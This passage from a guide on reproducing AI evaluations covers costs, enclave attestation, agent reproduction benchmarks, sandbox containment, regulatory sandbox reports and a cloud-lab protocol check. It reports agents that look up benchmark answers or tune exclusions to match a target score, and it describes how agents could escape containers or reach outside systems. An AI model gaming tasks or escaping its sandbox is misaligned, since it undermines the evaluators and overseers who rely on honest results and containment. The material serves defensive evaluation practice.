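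Caching therefore greatly reduces the price. The table uses list prices for two models, which Kapoor and colleagues recorded in September 2025. A million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. For a million output tokens, the prices were $75 and $0.40. Newer models have since overtaken both, so anyone planning a run will need current prices. The calculation assumes that each attempt includes 10,000 output tokens and 27,000 new input tokens, and that the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for the other 389,000 input tokens, which are cached.

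| | One attempt | One run of 500 tasks | Nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, no caching | $7.00 | $3,500 | $31,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with caching | $1.74 | $870 | $7,800 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no caching | $0.05 | $23 | $205 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with caching | $0.01 | $5 | $48 |

The $3 per attempt in the invented case is between the two figures for Opus. The Princeton leaderboard's attempts cost about $1.84 each on average, although they covered very different tasks and models. Caching may save less than the table shows, because providers may delete cached text while an agent waits for a long test to finish. Rent for the sandboxes is extra.

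Harder tasks can use far more tokens. In the cyber-range test that OpenAI cites, an attempt that used the full budget of 100 million tokens would match the combined usage of 235 of these coding attempts.

For an open model, the team can rent graphics processors instead of paying per token. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 hours on NVIDIA A100 processors for the 40,000 attempts with the two models they hosted themselves, or a little over five minutes per attempt. At that rate, a run of 500 tasks would take about 44 hours and nine runs about 394 hours. If an hour costs $2, nine runs would cost about $790.

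Public computing programmes can cover some of these costs. Bjarnason and colleagues did part of their computing on Sweden's national academic infrastructure. In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives US researchers and educators time on public supercomputers, as well as cloud credits and some model access donated by companies. Supercomputer time is most useful to evaluators of open models, because a team testing a closed model needs credits with the developer or permission to use the model.

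### When the model and the tasks are both secret

A developer may refuse to release its model's weights, and an evaluator may need to keep its tasks private to prevent contamination. They have three ways to run the test.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the evaluator can see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks go to the developer | The tasks and all the results | Whatever the developer reports | The developer could train on the tasks or select favourable runs |
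| The model goes to the evaluator | The score and anything else the evaluator shares | The weights and all the results | Somebody could steal the weights |
| Both go into a secure enclave | Only the agreed output | Only the agreed output | The hardware or the agreed program could have a flaw |

Ordinary testing of a hosted model is a partial version of the first arrangement. The developer's servers receive the instructions and every file the agent opens, but the evaluator can keep the answer key and the hidden tests. This may be enough if the developer promises not to store or train on the requests, though the evaluator usually can't check that promise. NIST's hidden-dataset programme uses the second arrangement, since developers submit their models and NIST keeps the data.

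Grading can also expose confidential information. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation tool that calculates fixed-rule scores on the user's own server but sends the text to an outside company when a model does the grading. If the text includes personal data, EU law requires a formal data-processing agreement. Harbor's usage statistics are anonymous but include the names of the models and agents tested, so a team working on an unreleased model should turn them off.

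### How attestation works

A secure enclave encrypts its memory, so even the cloud company running the machine should not be able to read it. Before the two sides send their secrets, they need proof that the enclave is running the program they agreed on, which they get through a process called attestation.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, runs the tasks, grades the answers and releases only the score. Both inspect its source code, build it themselves and calculate its hash.
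2. The cloud machine starts the program in an enclave. The hardware calculates a hash of what it has loaded.
3. Each side sends the enclave a new random number. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs a report with the program's hash, the random number and the enclave's public key.
4. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with its own. The random number shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one. If the model runs on a graphics processor, that processor needs to prove its identity and settings too.
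5. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator the tasks, with the enclave's public key. Only the program inside can decrypt them.
6. The program runs the test and signs the score, together with hashes of the model and the tasks. It then deletes its copies.

In the earlier example, the agent solved 48 of 100 secret tasks. If the evaluator had run those tasks in an enclave, the developer would have received that score without seeing any of the tasks, and the evaluator would have known which model file produced it without seeing the weights. If the evaluator later published the tasks, anyone could check their hash against the signed result.

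Trials so far have been modest. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI, using public material in place of the secret model and questions. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that ran common audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside an enclave.

How much an enclave slows an evaluation depends on the hardware. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) benchmarked confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper graphics processors and found that it slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the graphics processor, so it nearly disappeared for large models and long texts. Large models run much more slowly in an enclave without a graphics processor. Agents are also harder to test this way than question-and-answer models, because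 the enclave has to hold hundreds of containers and run untrusted code near the weights.

Attestation proves which program processed which files, but it doesn't show that the tasks were valid. If 40 of the containers include solution files, the enclave will sign the inflated score. Attestation also doesn't show that the developer gives its customers the same model, unless the developer has committed to the hash of the version it sells and someone can check that version. Both sides still have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves.

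The secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Evaluators normally read transcripts to look for reward hacking and broken tasks, but these transcripts contain the evaluator's secret tasks and perhaps the model's private reasoning. The evaluator and the developer could agree beforehand that the program will release a random sample to a reviewer they both trust. They should also limit the number of runs, because a developer that can submit many slightly different models will learn something about the tasks from each score.

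### AI agents that redo the work

Agents can do part of the reproduction, and CORE-Bench measures how well. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues introduced it in 2024, with 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives a paper's code and data and has to answer questions about the results, such as the accuracy of a model or a value in a figure. At the easiest of the three levels, it also receives the output of the code. At the middle level, it gets a container definition and instructions for running the code. At the hardest level, it has to use the authors' notes to work out how to install and run everything.

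When the benchmark came out, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025, the leaderboard's maintainers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with their own harness and 78% with Claude Code. After they checked the grading by hand and corrected errors, the Claude Code score rose to 95%, and they considered the benchmark solved. Changing the harness and correcting the grading thus raised the same model's score by 53 percentage points.

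CORE-Bench uses papers whose code was known to run, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent can reproduce most published AI evaluations. Most of the studies that Angermeir and colleagues examined came without complete, runnable code and data. An agent can install missing packages and repair small bugs, which would save an outside team a lot of time, but it can't recover settings that nobody recorded, such as the temperature.

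Agents may also take shortcuts. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, instead of solving the task. An agent given the published score of 64% might similarly adjust exclusions or retries until its result matches. The team should withhold the published score until the agent has finished, and a person should read the code and logs before anyone reports a successful reproduction.

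### Keeping the agent contained

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. Shared platforms make such mistakes more serious, because a single wrong setting can affect many users' tests, and other customers' work may be running on the same machines. The operator should therefore check what an agent can reach before each risky run.

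Network access should be off unless the test needs it. Hawk blocks it by default. Inspect also blocks it in the configuration it generates for Docker, a common container program, but a custom configuration completely replaces the generated one. Because Docker allows outgoing connections by default, a team that writes its own file to set a memory limit could accidentally give the agent internet access. The operator has to check the final settings, including any supplied by the task.

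The sandbox's network rules don't cover the web search and code execution tools that some model providers run on their own servers, and METR's *Isolation Levels* advises evaluators to treat these tools as network access. Even if the sandbox allows only a list of approved sites, an agent may be able to upload data to one of them. For cybersecurity tests, the operator should check that every address on the list belongs to the test and not to somebody else with a similar name.

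Ordinary containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. An agent that takes over the kernel could control the machine and every other test running on it. UK AISI warns that a capable model may gain full administrator rights inside its container, so evaluators shouldn't depend on a restricted user account to contain it. Risky tests need a stronger barrier, such as a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

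METR recommends starting with one small run and checking what the sandbox is allowed to reach before scaling up. Hawk doesn't yet test automatically for ways out of the sandbox. An operator could add a simple check by having each new sandbox try to contact a harmless address that the operator owns, and cancelling the run if the connection succeeds. For high-risk tests, METR also recommends that a person approve the agent's actions as they happen and be able to stop the run.

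These precautions belong in the evaluation record because they can change the score. Some of Hawk's stronger barriers prevent older 32-bit programs from running or stop a container from briefly using extra memory. In one of METR's measurements, a loop started about 35 programs a second, one after another, under a strict setting and about 410 under a looser one. An agent that runs thousands of small commands could exceed its time limit under the strict setting but finish under the looser one.

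## Findings from regulatory sandboxes and public test facilities

Firms can use regulatory sandboxes to try AI products with patients or customers under an authority's supervision. Outside teams can rerun a coding benchmark on rented machines because it consists entirely of files, but they can't repeat these trials exactly because the people involved can't have the same consultation twice. A sandbox typically produces a test plan, data and a final report, but schemes differ greatly in how much of this they publish.

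### Exit reports under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox in operation. A package of amendments moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

Before a trial, the firm and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which under Article 58 of the EU AI Act covers the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. The methodology could include a fixed product version and measures chosen in advance, but the definition mentions neither. After the trial, an exit report describes the activities, the results and what the participants learned, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

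Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, that report becomes public only if the firm and the authority both explicitly agree, and even the European Commission needs the firm's agreement to read it. The report can still affect what reaches the market, because market regulators and certification bodies must take it "positively into account" and speed up their assessments to a reasonable extent. A hospital could therefore buy a product whose approval relied partly on tests whose results were never published.

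In December 2025, the Commission consulted on draft rules for running the sandboxes. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation* notes that the draft gave exit reports less legal force than a declaration of conformity, a firm's formal statement that its product meets the law. The draft also required public annual reports on sandbox activities. Europalov's *KI-forordningen*, a Norwegian page tracking the legislation, lists the final rules as published on 11 November 2026. Annual reports may show how many trials took place, but an outside team would need the details of a particular trial to check it.

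### One round of the AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) publishes more about its sandbox for AI medical devices, the AI Airlock. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the second round, from April 2025 to March 2026.

1. Developers had three weeks in June and July 2025 to apply, and 51 did.
2. The MHRA interviewed a shortlist, and a governance board approved seven candidates in September.
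3. The candidates and the MHRA's specialists wrote test plans together, mostly in November and December.
4. Testing began in December and January. Three candidates tested their products on data. The other four only took part in workshops, where experts discussed simulated scenarios.
5. The candidates spent about a month analysing their results and wrote case studies. The MHRA published its own report in June 2026 and the case studies in July.

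According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the MHRA helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the candidates carried out all the tests and analyses themselves. The research agency Woodnewton independently evaluated how well the Airlock worked for its participants, but did not assess whether the product results were correct.

In the Airlock, "real-world testing" means running a product separately from patient care, on retrospective or synthetic data. The MHRA writes that all three candidates did this, but one of them, Panakeia, reports that it did no testing in a real clinical environment. In an earlier blog post, *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the agency called the tests "only a snapshot" of the developers' wider validation work.

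### Checking three case studies

TORTUS listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Its developer, TORTUS AI, tested it with two safeguards switched on and off. The Shell removes statements that the consultation doesn't support, and the Context Guardrail blocks improper instructions typed by users. The table shows the share of notes with at least one unsupported statement that could influence a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. GPT-5.2 judged whether each unsupported statement could influence such a decision.

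| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Live consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both settings. The guardrail had a significant effect only in the simulations, where TORTUS AI had added a specially written prompt to every consultation. Real users rarely try to manipulate the system. (The drop from 39% to 30% looks large, but the statistical analysis used the share of each note affected, which barely changed.)

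An outside team could probably reproduce much of the simulated test. Most of the consultations come from three public datasets, and the case study includes the instructions given to the judging model. However, the case study's main text gives no version number for TORTUS, so the team couldn't be sure it had the same product. Nobody can rerun the live test, because TORTUS AI processed real consultations in the background without storing them.

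TORTUS AI did not fix all of its measures at the start. It had planned to study more variables, but dropped several to keep the sample large enough. It had also planned to develop its scoring questions with experts at a workshop, but wrote them afterwards. The reasons are sensible, but a reader needs the original plan to judge the changes.

A reader can also find an error without running anything. In the case study, 10% of the simulated notes contained a risky statement of any kind with both safeguards on, but 12% are reported to contain one in the "other" category, which is impossible if both figures describe the same notes.

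Panakeia's case study allows more checking of this kind. Its software, PANProfiler Colorectal, analyses microscope images of bowel cancer for signs of a fault in DNA repair. Panakeia tested it on 2,636 images from 791 patients at a hospital in Leeds, and the person running it did not know the laboratory results. The software detected 97.86% of the tumours with the fault (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 93.82% of the others (its specificity). It gave a definite answer in 80.01% of cases.

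Panakeia published these percentages without the underlying counts, but an outsider can work them out. The published figures all fit 274 correct results out of 280 for sensitivity and 1,716 out of 1,829 for specificity. The total of 2,109 results is far more than the 791 patients but is 80.01% of the images, so the percentages almost certainly describe images and leave out the 527 without a definite answer. Images from the same patient are related, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

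The same method can correct a probable misprint in Panakeia's comparison of versions 1.0 and 1.1. The share of version 1.0's negative results that were correct is given as 95.58%, which is outside its own confidence interval of 95.84% to 99.53%. The other figures fit 209 correct results out of 212, or 98.58%, so one digit is probably wrong. The percentages also imply that version 1.0 gave definite answers for 295 of 551 images, and version 1.1 for 439 of 545. Their accuracy figures therefore come from different sets of images. Panakeia does not say which version it used for the 791 patients.

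NHS England tested replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Safe Summarisation, a tool that condenses hospital notes, by running both models on synthetic notes. To meet the criteria, the newer model had to be significantly better on completeness and groundedness, and not significantly worse on any measure. Completeness improved, but readability got worse and groundedness showed no significant change, so the replacement did not meet the criteria.

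Readers can see this because NHS England listed its criteria, although a dated plan would be better evidence that it chose them before seeing the results. NHS England could also have set a margin for the largest acceptable decline, as in an equivalence test, instead of requiring that nothing become "significantly worse".

### What a second team can repeat

A live trial can't be rerun the way a benchmark can. The patients' conditions change, the staff learn how the product behaves, and the firm may update it. If doctors act on the product's output, they also change what happens next.

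The second team can run the product on stored cases instead. Panakeia's images don't change, so a team with those images and the right software version could try to reproduce the results. This tests the model but not how people use it. For example, a rerun of TORTUS on simulated consultations would again show a benefit from the guardrail, although TORTUS AI did not find that benefit in live use.

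To repeat the analysis, the team needs a table showing the result for each case, with names and other identifying details removed. With such a table for PANProfiler, the team could calculate the scores by patient and count the missing answers.

A second trial at another site would be a replication. Panakeia acknowledges that it used data from only one site and that its results need testing with other scanners and populations. The first result could still be right for Leeds even if the product did worse elsewhere.

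If a firm must delete data from a trial, an outside evaluator could take part while the trial is running. TORTUS AI's background system can already process the same consultation under several settings. An evaluator could add its own grader to that system and publish its own totals, though neither side could recheck a disputed note after the data is deleted.

### Other schemes and shared test sites

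Some American states have their own sandboxes. Utah can temporarily relax particular state rules for a firm that agrees to safeguards. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act allows tests of up to 36 months and requires firms to send the state quarterly reports. These reports help the regulator, but outsiders can use them only if the state releases them with enough detail about the product and the test. Singapore's 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot was closer to third-party evaluation. It paired organisations that used AI applications with specialist testing firms and published what they learned.

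The EU also co-funds Testing and Experimentation Facilities, networks of shared sites where developers try nearly finished products in realistic conditions. The networks cover health care, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. A shared site makes a second test easier to arrange. For example, two teams could send the same farm robot through the same field, although the weather and the crop would differ. The second team would need the robot, the first team's procedure, and permission to publish.

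The facilities exist mainly to help firms bring products to market, and a firm with a good result has little reason to pay for another test. A list of firms that have used a site is therefore not evidence that anyone reproduced their results.

### Confidentiality and publication

Firms and regulators have good reasons to keep some material private. A detailed report could reveal how a product works, and medical records can identify patients even without names. Firms may also stay away if they expect the regulator to publish their failures. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, lists three challenges for the EU's sandboxes, which are attractiveness to providers, capacity and coordination. A bad result could be especially damaging for a small firm, and 76% of the applicants to the Airlock's second round were micro or small enterprises.

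The Airlock had 51 applicants for seven places, so a scheme that publishes case studies can still attract firms. But the firms write the case studies themselves, which gives them some control over how a poor result is described. They might be less willing to join if an outsider wrote the case studies.

The case for publication is strongest when other people rely on the findings. An exit report that speeds up certification affects patients and competing firms as well as the firm that took part. Publication also lets readers catch mistakes, as the TORTUS and Panakeia figures show. If firms can veto publication, the public reports will probably come mostly from successful trials. A public list of every trial, including those that ended early, would at least show how many reports are missing. MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* is such a list for the first round, and it notes that one participant,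 Lenus Health, withdrew.

Medical records are too sensitive for the open data sharing in the White House's AI Action Plan, but the authority could keep the sensitive files and let an approved second team examine them, in a secure enclave if necessary. The public report could then include the methods and counts without the records.

### Terms for a sandbox agreement

The firm and the authority should settle these terms before testing starts, because afterwards the firm may have deleted the data or replaced the product.

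- The firm records the exact product version, including any outside model it uses, and logs every change. It reports results from different versions separately.
- The authority publishes a dated test plan with the measures, the pass marks and the rules for excluding cases. If the plan is confidential, it publishes a hash and releases the plan later.
- The firm keeps the test cases and outputs for a stated period, with legal permission for later checks. If it can't keep live data, it also tests the same version on a set that it can keep.
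- The report gives counts as well as percentages, and says whether they refer to patients, images or notes. It includes cases without a definite answer.
- A named second party may repeat the analysis and run the product on the stored cases, and may publish its findings even if they are unfavourable.
- The report states who designed, ran, analysed and paid for the trial.
- The authority publishes the report by a fixed date, even if the firm withdraws. The firm may ask to remove trade secrets or personal data, and the authority marks each removal and gives the reason.

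## Testing an AI result in a cloud laboratory, step by step

A second team can use a cloud laboratory's instruments to test a laboratory recipe again with fresh ingredients, although it can't rerun a live trial exactly.

Suppose an AI system proposes a recipe for making green fluorescent protein, a harmless protein that laboratories often use in tests because its glow is easy to measure. The developer claims that the recipe raises the yield by 40%. The recipe uses cell-free synthesis, in which an extract of broken-up bacteria makes the protein in a small well, without living cells. An outside team with no laboratory of its own wants to check the claim. This example is invented, but *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes similar cell-free experiments, which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and Ginkgo Bioworks's cloud laboratory carried out.

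### How a cloud laboratory works

Arias and Taylor, who have used the Emerald Cloud Lab, describe it in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*. A researcher writes an experiment as a series of function calls. Emerald's software turns these into laboratory instructions and schedules the work based on available instruments and reagents. Human operators do the steps that the lab's machines cannot. The software then uploads the data for the researcher to analyse.

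Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened a similar service in March 2026, with more than 70 instruments that customers access through a web browser. Its laboratory is made up of modular carts with robot arms, and magnetic tracks carry samples between the carts.

Ready-made services are simple to order but limited. Ginkgo's order form for testing cell-free protein expression lists a price of $39 per sample and a wait of up to ten days. The customer supplies a protein sequence and chooses one to three replicates (separate reactions with the same contents). The form has no field for a new reaction recipe, so the outside team would have to arrange a custom experiment to test one. That takes more skill and probably more money. Ireland (2022) reported in *What are Cloud Labs?* that Emerald charged academic customers about $24,000 a month to run three processes at once. Emerald's chief executive said new users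 needed about ten experiments before they felt comfortable.

### Step 1: claim, control recipe and pass mark

The team first has to agree with the developer on what "yield" means. In the GPT-5 experiments, the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% while the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%, and a careless writer could call either change a gain in yield. In the invented case, yield means grams of protein per litre of reaction after eight hours.

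They also have to agree on the control, the established recipe that the new one should beat. The laboratory will run both recipes side by side. If it prepares the control badly, the new recipe will look better than it is, so the team decides that a run counts only if the control reaches at least 80% of its published yield.

The team calculates with natural logarithms because a 40% gain multiplies the control's output by 1.40. On a log scale, this is a difference of ln(1.40), or about 0.34, whether the control produces 0.5 or 2 grams per litre.

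Finally, the team sets the pass mark at a gain of 20%, or 0.18 on the log scale. This is lenient, at half the claimed 40%, but a 20% gain would still be useful. The claim passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gain lies above the mark and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is undecided. Confirming the 40% figure itself would require an equivalence test. The team publishes these rules with a date before anyone runs the experiment.

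### Step 2: from recipe to machine instructions

Suppose the AI system's recipe reads: "Mix the extract, buffer and DNA well, spin at 3,000, incubate at 30 °C for 8 hours and read the fluorescence." An experienced technician would fill in the missing details from habit, but a machine needs a value for every setting.

| Written instruction | What the machine still needs |
|---|---|
| Mix well | The shaking speed and time, or the number of pipette strokes |
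| Spin at 3,000 | The unit, the duration and the temperature |
| Incubate at 30 °C for 8 hours | The moment when the 8 hours start, and whether to shake or seal the plate |
| Read the fluorescence | The wavelengths, the detector's sensitivity, and a calibration curve to convert brightness into grams |

These gaps can change the result. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that some centrifuges take their speed in revolutions per minute and others in multiples of gravity. In a rotor with a radius of 10 cm, 3,000 revolutions per minute produce about 1,000 times gravity, so a machine that reads the number as multiples of gravity would apply three times the intended force. The paper also cites an incubator manual that recommends waiting at least two hours after the display reaches the set temperature. If one site starts timing when it sends the command and another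 waits until the temperature is stable, the same instruction will keep their reactions at the set temperature for different lengths of time.

Recipes can also contain mistakes. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort them into four kinds: a wrong ingredient or setting, a missing step, quantities that conflict between steps, and an instruction too vague to follow. Their software looks for these mistakes, proposes repairs, and logs each one. If the available evidence cannot settle an ambiguity, the software leaves it to a person.

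Repairing a recipe is a problem when the purpose is to check an AI system's claim, because the laboratory then tests the repaired recipe instead of the original. The outside team should ask the developer to settle every ambiguity before the run and should report all changes. If the recipe works only after a chemist has corrected it, the developer can claim that the idea was useful, but not that the recipe worked as written.

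An AI agent can write the machine instructions too. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, asked their agent 65 times for instructions to mix colours in a simulated laboratory, and it got them right at the first attempt 63 times. In one of the two failures, the instructions left out the step of fetching a beaker before mixing. Automatic checks test, for instance, whether every device exists and every setting is within range, but someone still needs to read the instructions to check that they make sense.

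### Protocol languages and standards

Emerald's customers write their experiments in the company's Symbolic Lab Language. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Functions* describes commands for running experiments, managing samples and analysing data, which users can combine with the general-purpose Wolfram Language. A user can specify the samples and a few settings, and the software works out the remaining settings, which Emerald calls the "resolved options". For solid-phase extraction, a purification method, Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentSolidPhaseExtractionOptions* lists groups of settings, including those for loading, washing, elution and storage. Other functions check a planned step in advance. The one in Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentEvaporateOptions* reports whether the samples and settings are valid for an evaporation.

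The team should save the resolved options, including any defaults the software filled in, as well as the few lines it typed. Otherwise, a later change to those defaults could alter the experiment even if the team's code stayed the same, much as a hosted model's default settings can change an evaluation.

SiLA 2 is an open standard for connecting software to a single instrument. Each instrument provides a machine-readable description of the commands it accepts, such as "start shaking", and the properties it can report, such as its temperature. The controlling software can find the instrument on the laboratory's network, send it a command and follow the command's progress. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, point out that SiLA 2 has no way to state an instrument's safety limits, reserve the instrument for one user or attach an uncertainty to a result. They are promoting their own protocol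 to sit above SiLA 2, but these are real gaps for anyone comparing results from two sites.

Neither tool is enough to move a recipe between laboratories with different equipment. The Symbolic Lab Language belongs to one company's system, and SiLA 2 describes instruments, not experiments. Yang and colleagues proposed "experiment as code" to fill this gap. The researcher describes what should happen, such as a pump dispensing a certain volume at a certain rate. A compiler then checks the description against the current state of the laboratory and expands it into a graph of steps, adding checks and clean-up. A scheduler assigns the instruments. Before each step, the system checks again that the instrument is free and within its limits, then sends the command in the manufacturer's required format.

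LabCompiler similarly breaks an experiment into steps drawn from 26 standard actions. For example, "add dye to every occupied well" might become 17 separate transfers. LabCompiler then assigns each group of steps to a suitable machine, or to a person if no machine is suitable.

Yang and colleagues demonstrated their system in a single battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. In principle, a second site could run the same file on other instruments. Until somebody tests this by comparing results from two differently equipped sites, the outside team should have a specialist at each site review the translated instructions.

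### Step 3: safety and customer screening

The operator has to know who the customer is and what the experiment could produce. Ireland found biosecurity experts worried that people could use cloud laboratories for dangerous experiments without the oversight that an institution's own laboratory would provide. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that cloud laboratories are hard to fit into export controls. One likely reason is that a foreign customer may send only instructions and receive only data, so no goods cross a border.

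*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* notes that the Biden administration's framework for screening synthetic DNA orders includes a definition of a cloud laboratory.

For the protein recipe, the operator would confirm the team's identity and institution, ask about the purpose, compare the DNA with known dangerous sequences, and check whether the ingredients are hazardous alone or together. A common fluorescent protein should pass easily. The operator should also review the final machine instructions, because the code could be quite different from a harmless written summary.

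Zhu and colleagues propose a more formal system for approving individual steps, which sorts operations into four safety classes. Emergency stops are always allowed, and routine reversible steps need no special approval. Steps that are costly or use up an irreplaceable sample need either a person's confirmation or a standing permission. Hazardous steps always need a confirmation signed by a safety authority, plus evidence that the instrument's physical safeguards are working. The confirmation contains a hash of the exact settings and works only once, so an AI agent with approval to heat a sample to 40 °C could not use it to heat the sample to 90 °C. Nobody has yet tested the design at scale, and it depends on laboratories classifying their own instruments honestly.

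### Step 4: materials and lots

The team can ship materials to the laboratory, have a supplier deliver them directly, or use the laboratory's stock. According to Arias and Taylor, Emerald accepts DNA from users or directly from manufacturers and stocks many common buffers. The team should allow time for the DNA supplier's checks. A *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire reports new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

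Every bottle has a lot number, which identifies its manufacturing batch. The lot matters most for the bacterial extract, because two lots from the same supplier can differ in how much protein they make. If both recipes at a site use the same lot, a weak lot lowers both yields, so its effect mostly cancels out of the comparison unless the new recipe happens to suit one lot better than another.

If two sites run the test, the team should split each of two lots between them. If each site had its own lot, the team couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the lots or the sites. The team ships the extract frozen, with a temperature recorder in the box, and each site notes when it arrived and how many times it was thawed.

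### Step 5: calibration and blind controls

An instrument can give wrong results without showing an error message. Yang and colleagues give the example of an incubator whose calibration has lapsed. It displays the correct temperature while the real temperature inside is different, and every experiment in it finishes "successfully". Zhu and colleagues designed a protocol that would reject any task on an instrument with an expired calibration. According to Arias and Taylor, users at Emerald can look up the results of an instrument's last check.

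For the protein test, each laboratory can check its pipetting robot by weighing dispensed water and its fluorescence reader by measuring known amounts of purified protein. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentMeasureOsmolalityOptions* lists calibration as a separate group of settings for a different measurement, osmolality, so a customer can specify it along with the other settings.

The team then adds controls whose identity the laboratory doesn't know:

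- Wells with all the ingredients except the DNA should produce no protein.
- Six extra wells of the control recipe, under a different code name, should match the first six. With the measurement spread assumed below, the two averages should differ by less than about 0.11 on the log scale in 95% of runs.
- Two samples of purified protein, one 1.4 times as concentrated as the other, should differ by 0.34. If they differ by less, the reader may be too close to its maximum to detect a 40% gain.

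The team assigns all the samples to wells at random, because wells at the edge of the plate may dry out faster. Someone outside the laboratory keeps the list of codes until the analysis is complete.

The blinding can't be perfect, because the machine instructions have to state what goes into each well. A third party could mix the two recipes' buffers beforehand and send them in coded tubes. The operator's safety reviewers would still need to know what the tubes contain, so different people should handle the plates.

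### Step 6: more than one site

The numbers in this calculation are invented and are on the log scale. The measurement standard deviation is 0.10, so replicates of the same recipe at the same site typically vary by about 10%. The site-to-site standard deviation is 0.08, which is how much the new recipe's true advantage varies between laboratories, for instance because one shakes the plate harder. A laboratory that gets low yields from both recipes doesn't add to this variation.

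For S sites and a total of N replicates of each recipe, the standard error of the average gain is:

standard error = √(0.08²/S + 2 × 0.10²/N)

The 2 is there because the gain is a difference between two averages, each with its own measurement error.

| Design | Site variance | Measurement variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 replicates per recipe at one site | 0.0064 | 0.0017 | 0.090 |
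| 6 per recipe at each of two sites | 0.0032 | 0.0017 | 0.070 |
| 3 per recipe at each of four sites | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 per recipe at one site | 0.0064 | 0.00002 | 0.080 |

The first three designs each use 24 reactions. Splitting them between two sites leaves the measurement variance unchanged but halves the site variance, because the peculiarities of the two laboratories partly average out. Even a thousand replicates at one site would leave the standard error at 0.080, since they would all share that site's peculiarities. The replicates also have to be separate reactions, because reading one well six times would show only how consistent the plate reader is.

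If the recipe really raises the yield by 40%, it would pass the test only slightly more than half the time with one site, about 70% of the time with two, and about 85% with four.

The calculation treats the standard deviation between laboratories, 0.08, as known, but two sites are far too few to estimate it. They provide only one difference, which could be small by chance even if laboratories in general vary a lot. The 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate with two sites, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five. The team therefore has to take the figure from earlier comparisons between laboratories and say so in its report.

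The test is easier to arrange at two sites that use the same company's software and instruments, because both can run the same code. But both may also have the same wrong default setting, just as government institutes with a shared setup once had the same wrong filename. Using a site with different equipment makes the test closer to a replication, and a gain that appears at both sites is then stronger evidence for the recipe.

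### Step 7: raw data and instrument logs

Each laboratory should return the brightness of every well along with the calculated yields. The team also needs the calibration measurements, the resolved settings, the lot numbers, and a log of errors, repeated steps and manual interventions. The team can then use these records to repeat the whole analysis, which is the laboratory equivalent of re-scoring stored outputs.

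In an article on the startup site of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Emerald says it records measurements such as temperature, weight and volume for every operation. Arias and Taylor confirm that Emerald's software automatically keeps detailed histories of samples.

Instrument logs can be hard to interpret because each device has its own clock. If the incubator's clock is five minutes ahead of the robot's, the logs may show a plate reaching the robot before it left the incubator. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose recording the differences between clocks and linking each event to the one that caused it. A reader could then tell whether an instruction was wrong, a safety check blocked an action, or a device failed. Much of their system is still at the planning stage.

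Zhu and colleagues would require every result to include its unit, its uncertainty, a reference to the calibration, the exact settings and a digital signature. The signature would show which laboratory issued the result and that nobody had altered it since. A signed result can still be wrong if, for example, the extract thawed in transit.

### Step 8: the decision

The team first checks that the controls worked, then opens the list of codes and averages the two sites' results. With a standard error of 0.070, the 90% interval extends 0.115 in each direction. The four possible outcomes below are invented, with the intervals converted back to percentages.

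| Gain at site A (log) | Gain at site B (log) | Average gain | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.26 | 36% | 22% to 53% | Pass |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 26% | 12% to 41% | Undecided; the recipe helps, but perhaps by less than 20% |
| 0.05 | −0.01 | 2% | −9% to 14% | Fail |
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 23% | 10% to 38% | Undecided; find out why the sites differ |

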